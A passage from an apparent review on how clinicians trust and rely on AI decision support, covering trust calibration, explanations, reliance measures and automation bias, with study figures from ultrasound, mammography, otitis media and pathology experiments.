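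Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the reliability of the advice. Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular patients. If software reads 95% of standing chest X-rays correctly but only 70% of those taken with a portable machine, and four in five X-rays are standing ones, its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who expects 90% accuracy on every X-ray is right on average, but trusts the software far too much when the patient is too ill to stand and needs the portable machine.

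*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants who saw those cases did not report understanding the system any better, so people may be able to calibrate their trust without the understanding that the third premise requires.

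Researchers can test whether clinicians' trust in AI is calibrated only if they know how much trust was warranted. None of the ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review tried to establish this.

### What clinicians say they need

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, 2025) reviewed 27 studies published between January 2020 and November 2024. Most were small interview studies, though one surveyed 1,176 ophthalmologists. The review groups the influences on trust into eight themes.

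| Theme | What raised trust | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| System transparency | Earlier use, validation in randomised trials | Opaque algorithms, unclear recommendations |
| Training and familiarity | Training and experience with the system | Too little training |
| System usability | Watching the system work, colleagues' endorsement | Disrupted work, threats to autonomy |
| Clinical reliability | Agreement with clinical judgement, less work | Doubts about accuracy |
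| Credibility and validation | Sound development methods | Little testing elsewhere |
| Ethical considerations | Credible developers, involvement of those affected | Fear of liability and clinical errors |
| Human-centred design | Explanations that clinicians can interpret | Fear of dehumanised care |
| Customisation and control | Freedom to adjust the system and ask questions | Fear of bias and job losses |

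The review's themes overlap more than their names suggest. It puts validation in trials under transparency, and explanations under human-centred design. It does not rank the themes, so the headings are not evidence that disclosure matters most. Eight of its summaries of individual studies name transparency as an influence on trust, and eight mention accuracy.

Tun concludes that health workers need explainable models, among other things. Interviews are useful for finding concerns that questionnaire designers didn't anticipate, such as fear of liability. They are weaker evidence about causes, because clinicians may not know what would change their minds.

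Kelly and colleagues studied how trust forms by interviewing psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out an AI model on invented patient records. The model used patients' questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments would suit them: those for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. Trust developed in three steps. The psychologists first worked out what the model was doing, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided to rely on it under certain conditions.

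Explanations helped with the first step, especially when they resembled what the psychologists already used. The model displayed evidence for and against each prediction, grouped answers into totals like those of ordinary clinical questionnaires, and showed uncertainty as a shape that was wider for less certain predictions. But the psychologists accepted the model only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, and only with safeguards, such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance. Their trust therefore depended on more than the explanations, and a single score would have hidden its limits.

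Clinicians may also rely on their institutions to decide whether an AI tool can be trusted. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that trust and accountability rested largely with institutions. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on how to act on an output. Relying on the institution is reasonable only if the hospital has tested the software on its own patients.

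Clinicians tend to put performance first when researchers ask them what affects their trust in AI. Health professionals interviewed for *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* treated accuracy and reliability as the main preconditions for trust. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust, although the professionals also consistently asked for explanations.

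### When explainability counts for more than accuracy

In Ríos-Díaz's experiment, 275 Spanish health professionals each rated 16 descriptions of clinical AI that varied on eight factors. Three concerned outcomes: the AI's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis. The other five were the familiarity of the interface, explainability, agreement within the clinical team, supervision and personalisation.

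| Feature of the description | Effect on trust (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Team consensus | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

If each feature were either present or absent and the effects added up, an explainable AI with low accuracy would gain more trust than an unexplained one with high accuracy (0.63 versus 0.10). A developer could then gain more trust by adding an explanation to a poor model than by improving its accuracy. Such trust could be well calibrated only if the explainable systems were also the accurate ones.

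This result calls for more caution, partly because the size of a coefficient depends on how much the feature varied. A weak response to accuracy would be reasonable if the descriptions offered a choice between, say, 92% and 94%, but more worrying if the choice was between 60% and 95%. Professionals may also have discounted the stated accuracy because developers' figures are often better than results in practice. Team consensus can be evidence of whether the advice is right, since colleagues who have used an AI may have seen it fail. A familiar interface or an explanation is much weaker evidence.

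Ríos-Díaz also reports that the five non-outcome features accounted for 80.3% of the total effect on trust. If all eight features had equal effects, these five would account for 62.5%, so part of the 80.3% reflects how many features of each type the descriptions contained. This does not affect the comparison between explainability and accuracy.

Another vignette study found a weaker connection between explainability and trust. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students*, 68 clinicians each rated one of three scenarios. Average explainability ratings ranged from 3.92 for a triage system to 4.54 for a cancer system, but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly. The groups were so small that only a large difference would have been detectable.

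Patients may weigh the attributes of AI advice differently from professionals. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), accuracy outweighed every other attribute when US adults considered AI-assisted medical visits. The contrast may be partly due to the task, because people choosing between options may compare accuracy figures more carefully than people rating one description at a time.

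All these participants were reacting to descriptions, so none of the vignettes can show how trust changes after a clinician has seen the software make a mistake.

### The gestational-age experiment

Nicolson and colleagues measured trust, reliance, confidence and accuracy in the same clinicians using a real model. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

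Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three rounds, at least 24 hours apart. In the first round they worked alone. In the second they also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks. The third added an explanation, which highlighted parts of the image and matched them with similar parts of images from the training data. A clinician reasons similarly when they think a fetus is 30 weeks old because it looks like another 30-week fetus. The model used these comparisons to calculate its estimate, and the four shown covered 80% of its reasoning on average. If the explanation failed to raise trust, it is therefore unlikely that this was because it misrepresented the model.

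| Measure | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The model's estimate significantly reduced the error, by about a third. Adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days on average across the ten individual results, but this effect was not significant (95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse). Nicolson and colleagues also measured reliance by how far clinicians moved from their first answer towards the model's, and the explanation did not significantly change it.

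If anything, trust fell, though none of the changes on the trust questionnaire was significant. Ten people are too few to rule out a real decline. If individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the average would have had to move by about 0.7 points to reach significance. The clinicians' agreement that they would be comfortable using such software in their own practice fell significantly, from 4.30 before the study to 3.50 after it.

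Confidence rose significantly but trust did not, so using confidence as a marker of trust would have led to the opposite conclusion. However, the rise with explanations was only 0.06 points and may reflect practice, since the explanations always came last. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave more ratings of 2 and 4 and fewer of 3. They may have used the explanations to separate easy images from hard ones, a benefit that the average would not show.

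Clinicians varied widely around the averages. With the explanation, six became more accurate and four became less accurate, with changes in error ranging from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. One clinician whose error fell by 7.1 days went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and wrote that seeing where the model looked had improved their trust and understanding. Another, whose agreement dropped from 97% to 69% and whose error grew by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them.

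The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, well below the clinicians' error in any round. The clinicians would have done better on average by accepting all its estimates, so a drop in trust was probably unwarranted. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's comparisons did not match how they judged the images themselves. If so, they were reacting to unfamiliar reasoning rather than poor advice. One clinician thought that proof of accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is an example of extrinsic trust.

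Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rated helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit. Ríos-Díaz also found that demographics explained only about 6% of the variation in people's baseline trust. A hospital therefore can't assume, for example, that its younger staff will trust the software most or gain most from explanations.

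In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a breast cancer experiment, more detailed explanations also had no significant effect on trust. But clinicians trusted the AI more after using it than before, whichever version they used. Experience with the software may have mattered more than the explanations, as several clinicians in Tun's review believed.

### Skipped and misapplied explanations

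Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise two studies by Naiseh and colleagues that help show why an explanation can fail to calibrate trust. The participants in both studies were physicians and pharmacists who prescribe or check cancer treatment.

*Explainable recommendation: when design meets trust calibration* (2021) describes interviews with 16 prescribers about five types of explanation, and later work with eight on possible designs. The prescribers generally welcomed explanations but made two kinds of error when using them.

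- **Skipping.** They decided without properly reading the explanation. Some weren't interested or did not want the delay, and others found it repetitive, complicated or irrelevant to the case.
- **Misapplying.** They misunderstood the explanation, or searched it for support for a decision they had already made.

Even an accurate explanation cannot change a pharmacist's trust if they skip it. Misapplying an explanation may be worse than skipping it. A doctor who already favours a full dose of chemotherapy can read down a list of factors until one supports it, then feel that the software has confirmed the decision. Naiseh and colleagues suggested that affect-based trust may cause both errors by overriding deliberate thought. If so, clearer wording alone will not prevent them.

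*How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (2023) compared four types of explanation with no explanation among 41 participants who regularly used decision support. Participants found similar past cases and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other types, but did not consider the AI more competent when it used them. Their trust did vary with the type of explanation. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the same pattern for almost all types of explanation, which change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

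A general rise in acceptance can still improve average results. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations raise acceptance from 70% to 80% whether or not the AI is right. Clinicians then accept eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones. But patients are worse off overall if accepting a wrong chemotherapy recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

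### What a trust score can reveal about safety

A hospital can use a trust questionnaire to learn whether staff are likely to ignore a reliable tool. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025) found 20 articles that discuss trust as something clinicians need enough of before they will adopt an AI. A low score is a reason to investigate, and comments like those of the sonographers can show whether the problem is the advice or how the software presents it.

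A high trust score is hard to interpret because it doesn't show whether a doctor trusts right recommendations more than wrong ones. Two doctors might each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. One rates their trust in every recommendation at 4 out of 5. The other's ratings average 4.75 for the right ones and 1 for the wrong ones. Both doctors have an average trust of 4 and could give the same answer on an end-of-day questionnaire, but the first is far more likely to follow the 20 errors.

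Researchers could tell the two apart by asking for a trust rating with each recommendation and including some recommendations they know are wrong. A useful explanation would widen the gap between the ratings for right and wrong advice, even if average trust stayed the same or fell. Hospitals could run a cruder check when an update changes the software's accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply and staff trust the software exactly as much as before, their trust depends on something other than accuracy.

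## Appropriate reliance and automation bias

The fourth premise is that clinicians whose trust matches the AI's reliability will accept its correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. In experiments, clinicians often do neither. In a Swedish study of ear infections, physicians and medical students abandoned 54% of their correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them, and stayed wrong in 49% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them. Their average accuracy still rose, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden both problems.

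### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the clinician can accept or reject it.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these outcomes. They stress that appropriate reliance means distinguishing right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. A doctor who accepts all the advice of software that is right 95% of the time will do well on average, but is complying with the software rather than judging its advice.

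The table classifies decisions by how they turned out, which the clinician cannot know in advance. A doctor who can't judge a rare skin condition and follows software with a good record acts sensibly, even when the software is wrong. A single case of over-reliance is therefore not evidence of carelessness. The important measure is whether the doctor accepts wrong advice less often than right advice.

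It is also unclear what "accepting" advice means when the clinician already agreed with the AI, since the advice changed nothing. Most researchers deal with this by asking for an answer both before and after the advice appears, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. In ordinary use, however, software usually gives its advice before the clinician has decided anything, and clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway.

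### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and an AI each decide whether 100 patients have a disease, and the clinician answers before seeing the AI's answer. They agree on 70 patients, and 65 of those shared answers are correct. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is correct for 20 and the clinician for 10. In total, the clinician's initial answers are correct for 75 patients and the AI's for 85.

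Without explanations, the clinician switches to the AI's answer in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI is right, and in 3 of the 10 where it is wrong. With explanations, the clinician switches in 14 of the 20 and 6 of the 10. The number of correct final answers is

without explanations: 65 + 10 + 7 = 82

with explanations: 65 + 14 + 4 = 83

The table applies the common measures of reliance to these numbers.

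| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 82% | 83% |
| Agreement | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 83% | 90% |
| Switching rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the two first differed | 43% | 67% |
| Acceptance of right advice | switches to a right AI answer ÷ first disagreements where the AI was right | 50% | 70% |
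| Acceptance of wrong advice | switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ first disagreements where the AI was wrong | 30% | 60% |

Agreement and switching rise, but neither measures whether the clinician switched in the right cases. Only the last two rows separate right advice from wrong, and acceptance of wrong advice doubles. Researchers call acceptance of right advice *relative AI reliance*. They often report the last row in reverse, as the share of wrong advice that the clinician resisted. This share, called *relative self-reliance*, falls from 70% to 40%.

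An older way of measuring over-reliance also counts cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. The AI is wrong in 15 cases altogether, and the clinician ends up with its wrong answer in 8 of them (53%) without explanations and 11 (73%) with them. The clinician would have made five of those errors anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments used this older measure, so two papers can report different rates of "over-reliance" for identical behaviour.

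Average accuracy doesn't show the doubling because it reflects only the net result. The explanations led the clinician to accept four more correct recommendations and three more wrong ones, a net gain of one.

The gain from explanations also depends on how often the AI is right when it and the clinician disagree. At the same acceptance rates, explanations would not change accuracy if the AI were right in 18 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20, and would lower accuracy if it were right in fewer than 18. That could easily happen at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

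Clinicians can sometimes be more accurate overall by accepting every recommendation, including the wrong ones. A clinician who did so here would be right in 85 cases, more than in either condition, but would repeat all ten of the AI's avoidable errors. One who accepted every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one would be right in 95.

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or a percentage, acceptance is a matter of degree. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

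weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and 1 means the pathologist fully adopted it. The weight is negative if the pathologist moves away from the AI's figure, and undefined if the two initial estimates were the same. Like the switching rate, it measures how much influence the advice had, but not whether that influence was good. If 22% of the cells are actually cancerous, the move to 30% made the estimate worse.

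### What automation bias is

The FDA warns of *automation bias*, especially when clinicians are short of time. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Over-reliance is what happened in a particular case, and automation bias is one possible cause of it.

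The definition covers two kinds of error. In the first, an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a nurse who was collecting Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, from an automated cabinet whose screen displayed diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record but assumed the screen was correct. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

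In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem, such as early sepsis, because the system did not flag it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and its cases contained far more AI errors than usual, but the drop is large. Errors of omission are also hard to find afterwards because there is no recommendation on record to question.

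*Automation complacency* overlaps with automation bias. It means monitoring a system's output too little, typically after the system has worked well for a long time. The nurse was not complacent, because they compared both sources and saw the conflict. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Complacency is hard to distinguish from errors of omission, and Goddard's doctoral thesis on automation bias notes that researchers have not defined complacency well.

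*Anchoring* is the influence of the first piece of information a person receives, whatever its source, on their later judgment. A referral letter that suggests pneumonia can anchor a doctor as effectively as software can. A doctor who makes a first estimate alone may also anchor on that estimate and be less likely to accept good advice from the AI.

### From cockpits to clinics

Research on automation bias began in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, notes that autopilots failed to eliminate crashes partly because imperfect automated guidance made crews complacent and impaired their decisions. *Check the box!* reports that adding a second person did not help in a flight simulator, where crews were as prone to automation bias as pilots flying alone.

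In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies from healthcare and other fields, including 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved. Most of the research found that decision support improved performance overall, but they argued that this research often overlooked the new errors the software introduces. They identified several influences on automation bias, including the user's experience, trust and confidence, as well as workload, task complexity and time pressure.

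Their review also found that clinicians in the healthcare studies changed a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Later papers often quote both figures. The 26% is a relative increase, so clinicians who would have been wrong in 20% of cases unaided would be wrong in about 25% with bad advice. Most of the software in these studies was older than today's AI, and little of it read images.

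In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to check. Human factors specialists had mostly linked the bias to people juggling several tasks, such as pilots who fly while watching instruments. Lyell and Coiera suggested that cognitive load was the common factor in both settings. Their evidence was patchy because few studies had tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

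In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 people using prescribing software whose alerts were sometimes wrong. Between 52% and 66% of participants made errors of commission, depending on the scenario. Wrong decision support also increased errors of omission by 25% to 33%. Similar mistakes have harmed real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received unnecessary drugs for it.

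### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

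| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the table compares their accuracy after wrong suggestions with their accuracy after right ones, not with their accuracy without advice. Right suggestions presumably raised the figures in the first column, so each gap is larger than the share of right answers that the radiologists gave up because of the AI.

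The influence of incorrect advice may have little to do with whether it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice but were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

#### Ear infections

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, recorded answers both before and after the advice, which makes the separate rates possible. They showed 259 primary care physicians and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each one as normal, acutely infected, or containing fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with probabilities from an invented AI, which was right about 18 and wrong about 3. The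 paper's counts of individual decisions give these rates:

| First answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 284 (9%) |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 174 (54%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 746 (49%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 411 (90%) |

The second row shows over-reliance and the third shows under-reliance. In the first row, participants abandoned 9% of their right answers even though the AI agreed with them. Some people evidently change their minds on a second look whatever the AI suggests, so the AI did not cause all of the 54%. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder. On their own, participants had classified them correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others, and answers to hard questions are probably less stable.

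The paper reports that accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but these counts give a final accuracy of 70%. The mismatch is in the photographs the AI got right, so the true rate of under-reliance could be well below 49%. The over-reliance figure is unaffected.

On the three photographs with wrong advice, participants' accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, but their average confidence stayed at 3.2 out of 6.

#### Tumour cells

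In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI instead of invented advice. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. This percentage helps determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimate and some explanation of it. In each round, they worked on half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

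The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common genetic test. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected an error in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so these switches were wrong more often than right even though the average error fell.

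Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 cases as a share of all assessments, and compare it with the 6% to 11% in the earlier review. The 7% and the 54% have different denominators, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean the bias is milder.

| | Right answers lost after wrong advice, share of all cases | Share of cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong |
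|---|---|---|
| Worked example, without explanations | 3% | 30% |
| Worked example, with explanations | 6% | 60% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 3% | 54% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | – |

The pathologists did worse on the first measure than the participants in the ear study. That measure is low when the AI is usually right, because clinicians have few chances to follow bad advice. It estimates how much harm a particular system does, while the second measure shows how well clinicians resist its errors.

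Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because an expert who estimates 27% one day might easily estimate 23% two weeks later. No group repeated the task unaided, so the number of such changes is unknown.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the experts' final estimates put a weight of about 0.55 on their own first figure and 0.44 on the AI's, which the researchers interpret as anchoring. But taking advice always moves an estimate towards it, and the researchers cite the view that a weight of about 0.5 is rational for well-meant advice from an independent source. Their finding that the AI's estimate still influenced the experts when it was poor, though less strongly, is stronger evidence of anchoring.

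#### Patients whose recovery contradicted the AI

A clinician who follows wrong advice might still learn from what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

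The labels made no difference to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Label | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
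| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five of those patients failed to recover because they were falsely labelled. Doctors who rely on a false label can therefore harm patients by withholding a good treatment as well as by giving a bad one.

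The AI only partly explains the physicians' belief in the useless drug. People tend to credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway, and these physicians did so for both groups. The effect of the label is the difference of about 20 points between the groups.

The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it looks. An average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers this small, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 points or more about a third of the time. Following the labels weakened the evidence further, because it left only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group for comparison. Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have reasonably deferred to a classification they could not judge independently, but argue that the recoveries should at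 least have changed the ratings.

Attitudes towards AI made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than the others. As in other cases, answers to a question about trust did not predict reliance.

### Rejecting right advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and 8 reported a measure of under-reliance. But under-reliance can cause more errors. In the ear study, participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 746 times and gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice 174 times. Even if the paper's other figures are the correct ones, the first error was still roughly three times as common as the second. This is because an AI that is usually right gives clinicians many more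 chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

The worked example shows the same pattern. Without explanations, the clinician misses ten possible corrections and makes three new errors. A hospital that tried only to stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice would address the smaller problem, unless those three errors were much more harmful.

Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* distinguishes two sources of under-reliance. *Aversion bias* is scepticism towards an AI despite strong evidence that it performs well. An experienced clinician may also prefer familiar methods. The sonographers who estimated fetal age are a possible example, since they would have done better on average by adopting all the model's estimates.

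*Alert fatigue* comes from experience with the system itself. Clinicians who have seen many false alarms start to ignore all alerts. This is understandable with Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor, where a doctor who dismissed every flag would have been right 88% of the time. But that doctor would also have ignored every warning that mattered, so accuracy alone would not reveal the under-reliance, just as it did not reveal over-reliance in the worked example.

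Clinicians can also have good reasons to reject advice that turns out to be right. They may have information about the patient that the software lacks, or may have seen the software fail on similar cases. As with over-reliance, researchers have to look at many decisions to tell poor judgement from bad luck.

### Experience and workload

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study kept more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones. In the ear study, when medical students were right at first and the AI was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer about 58% of the time, compared with about 47% for physicians with at least 11 years of experience. The experienced physicians also failed less often to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right (about 40% compared with 52%). This means they were better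 at telling good advice from bad, not only less willing to change their answers.

However, Hedman and colleagues go too far when they write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians. They measure automation bias by dividing the number of right answers lost by the number kept, and they treat any result above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The experienced group scored 0.9, which means it still lost nearly half of its right answers. Its accuracy on the three photographs with wrong advice fell from 56% to 36%.

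In the pathology study, experts with longer careers gave the AI's advice less weight. The weight fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. This fits the *theory of technology dominance*, which predicts that reliance falls as experience with the task grows. But giving less weight to all advice means losing some of the AI's corrections as well as avoiding some of its errors.

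Medical training alone may offer little protection against automation bias. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in physicians as in their earlier experiments with anonymous internet users. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no relevant knowledge to apply. This suggests that experience helps when it lets clinicians judge the advice for themselves, so a senior radiologist could be as vulnerable as a novice when the software covers an unfamiliar condition.

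The evidence on workload is less consistent. The countdown in the pathology study increased the average weight that experts gave the AI from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts gave up a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In those cases, their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but there were so few cases, and the errors varied so much, that the difference could easily be due to chance.

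In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues also cite studies from outside medicine, some of which found that time pressure increased reliance on automation and others that it reduced it. The effect may depend largely on whether following the advice is quicker than ignoring it. A countdown also differs from the pressure in a busy clinic, which comes from waiting patients and lets clinicians choose which cases to hurry.

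### Errors that are too frequent

The made-up suggestions in the mammography study were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than those from software in clinical use. The AI in the ear study was wrong 14% of the time, and the labels in the physicians' experiments carried no information. Researchers make errors this frequent so that participants see enough of them in a practical number of cases. If an AI made one error in 50 cases, a radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions.

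High error rates inflate the total harm. The number of right answers lost to bad advice is roughly

number of cases × share where the AI is wrong × share of those the clinician would get right alone × acceptance of wrong advice

Suppose that when the AI is wrong, clinicians working alone would be right in 60% of cases, but they accept the AI's wrong advice in half of the cases they would have got right. They would then lose 90 correct answers in every 1,000 cases with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, and 15 with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

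That calculation assumes that clinicians accept wrong advice at the same rate however often the AI is wrong, which is doubtful. People who see an AI make obvious mistakes may become wary, so an experiment in which the AI errs often could underestimate how readily clinicians follow a rare error. If complacency grows with a system's reliability, clinicians should accept a larger share of its errors as those errors become less common. A radiologist who has seen 500 good suggestions in a row has less reason to question the next one than a participant who has just seen three bad ones.

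The participants and tasks also limit what these experiments can show. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people, often on tasks outside their expertise. The studies of clinicians described here avoid that problem, but the clinicians judged isolated images or imaginary patients, with no consequences for anyone. A radiologist in a clinic can compare earlier scans or ask a colleague, and has more reason to do so when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

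## What explanations do when the advice is wrong

Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong advice. In a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians, a biased AI lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and by about 9 points when heat maps showed that the AI was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray. Explanations seem better at getting clinicians to accept correct advice. A likely reason is that an explanation helps people catch wrong advice only when it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. This account fits most of the experiments, but not all.

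To test the fourth premise, researchers have to vary both the explanation and the quality of the advice, because an average like Haag's can hide opposite effects when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

### Heat maps of a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) trained AI models to base their predictions on the wrong features, then showed clinicians those features. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heat map highlighted signs of age on the chest X-ray, such as low bone density, when it should have highlighted the lungs.

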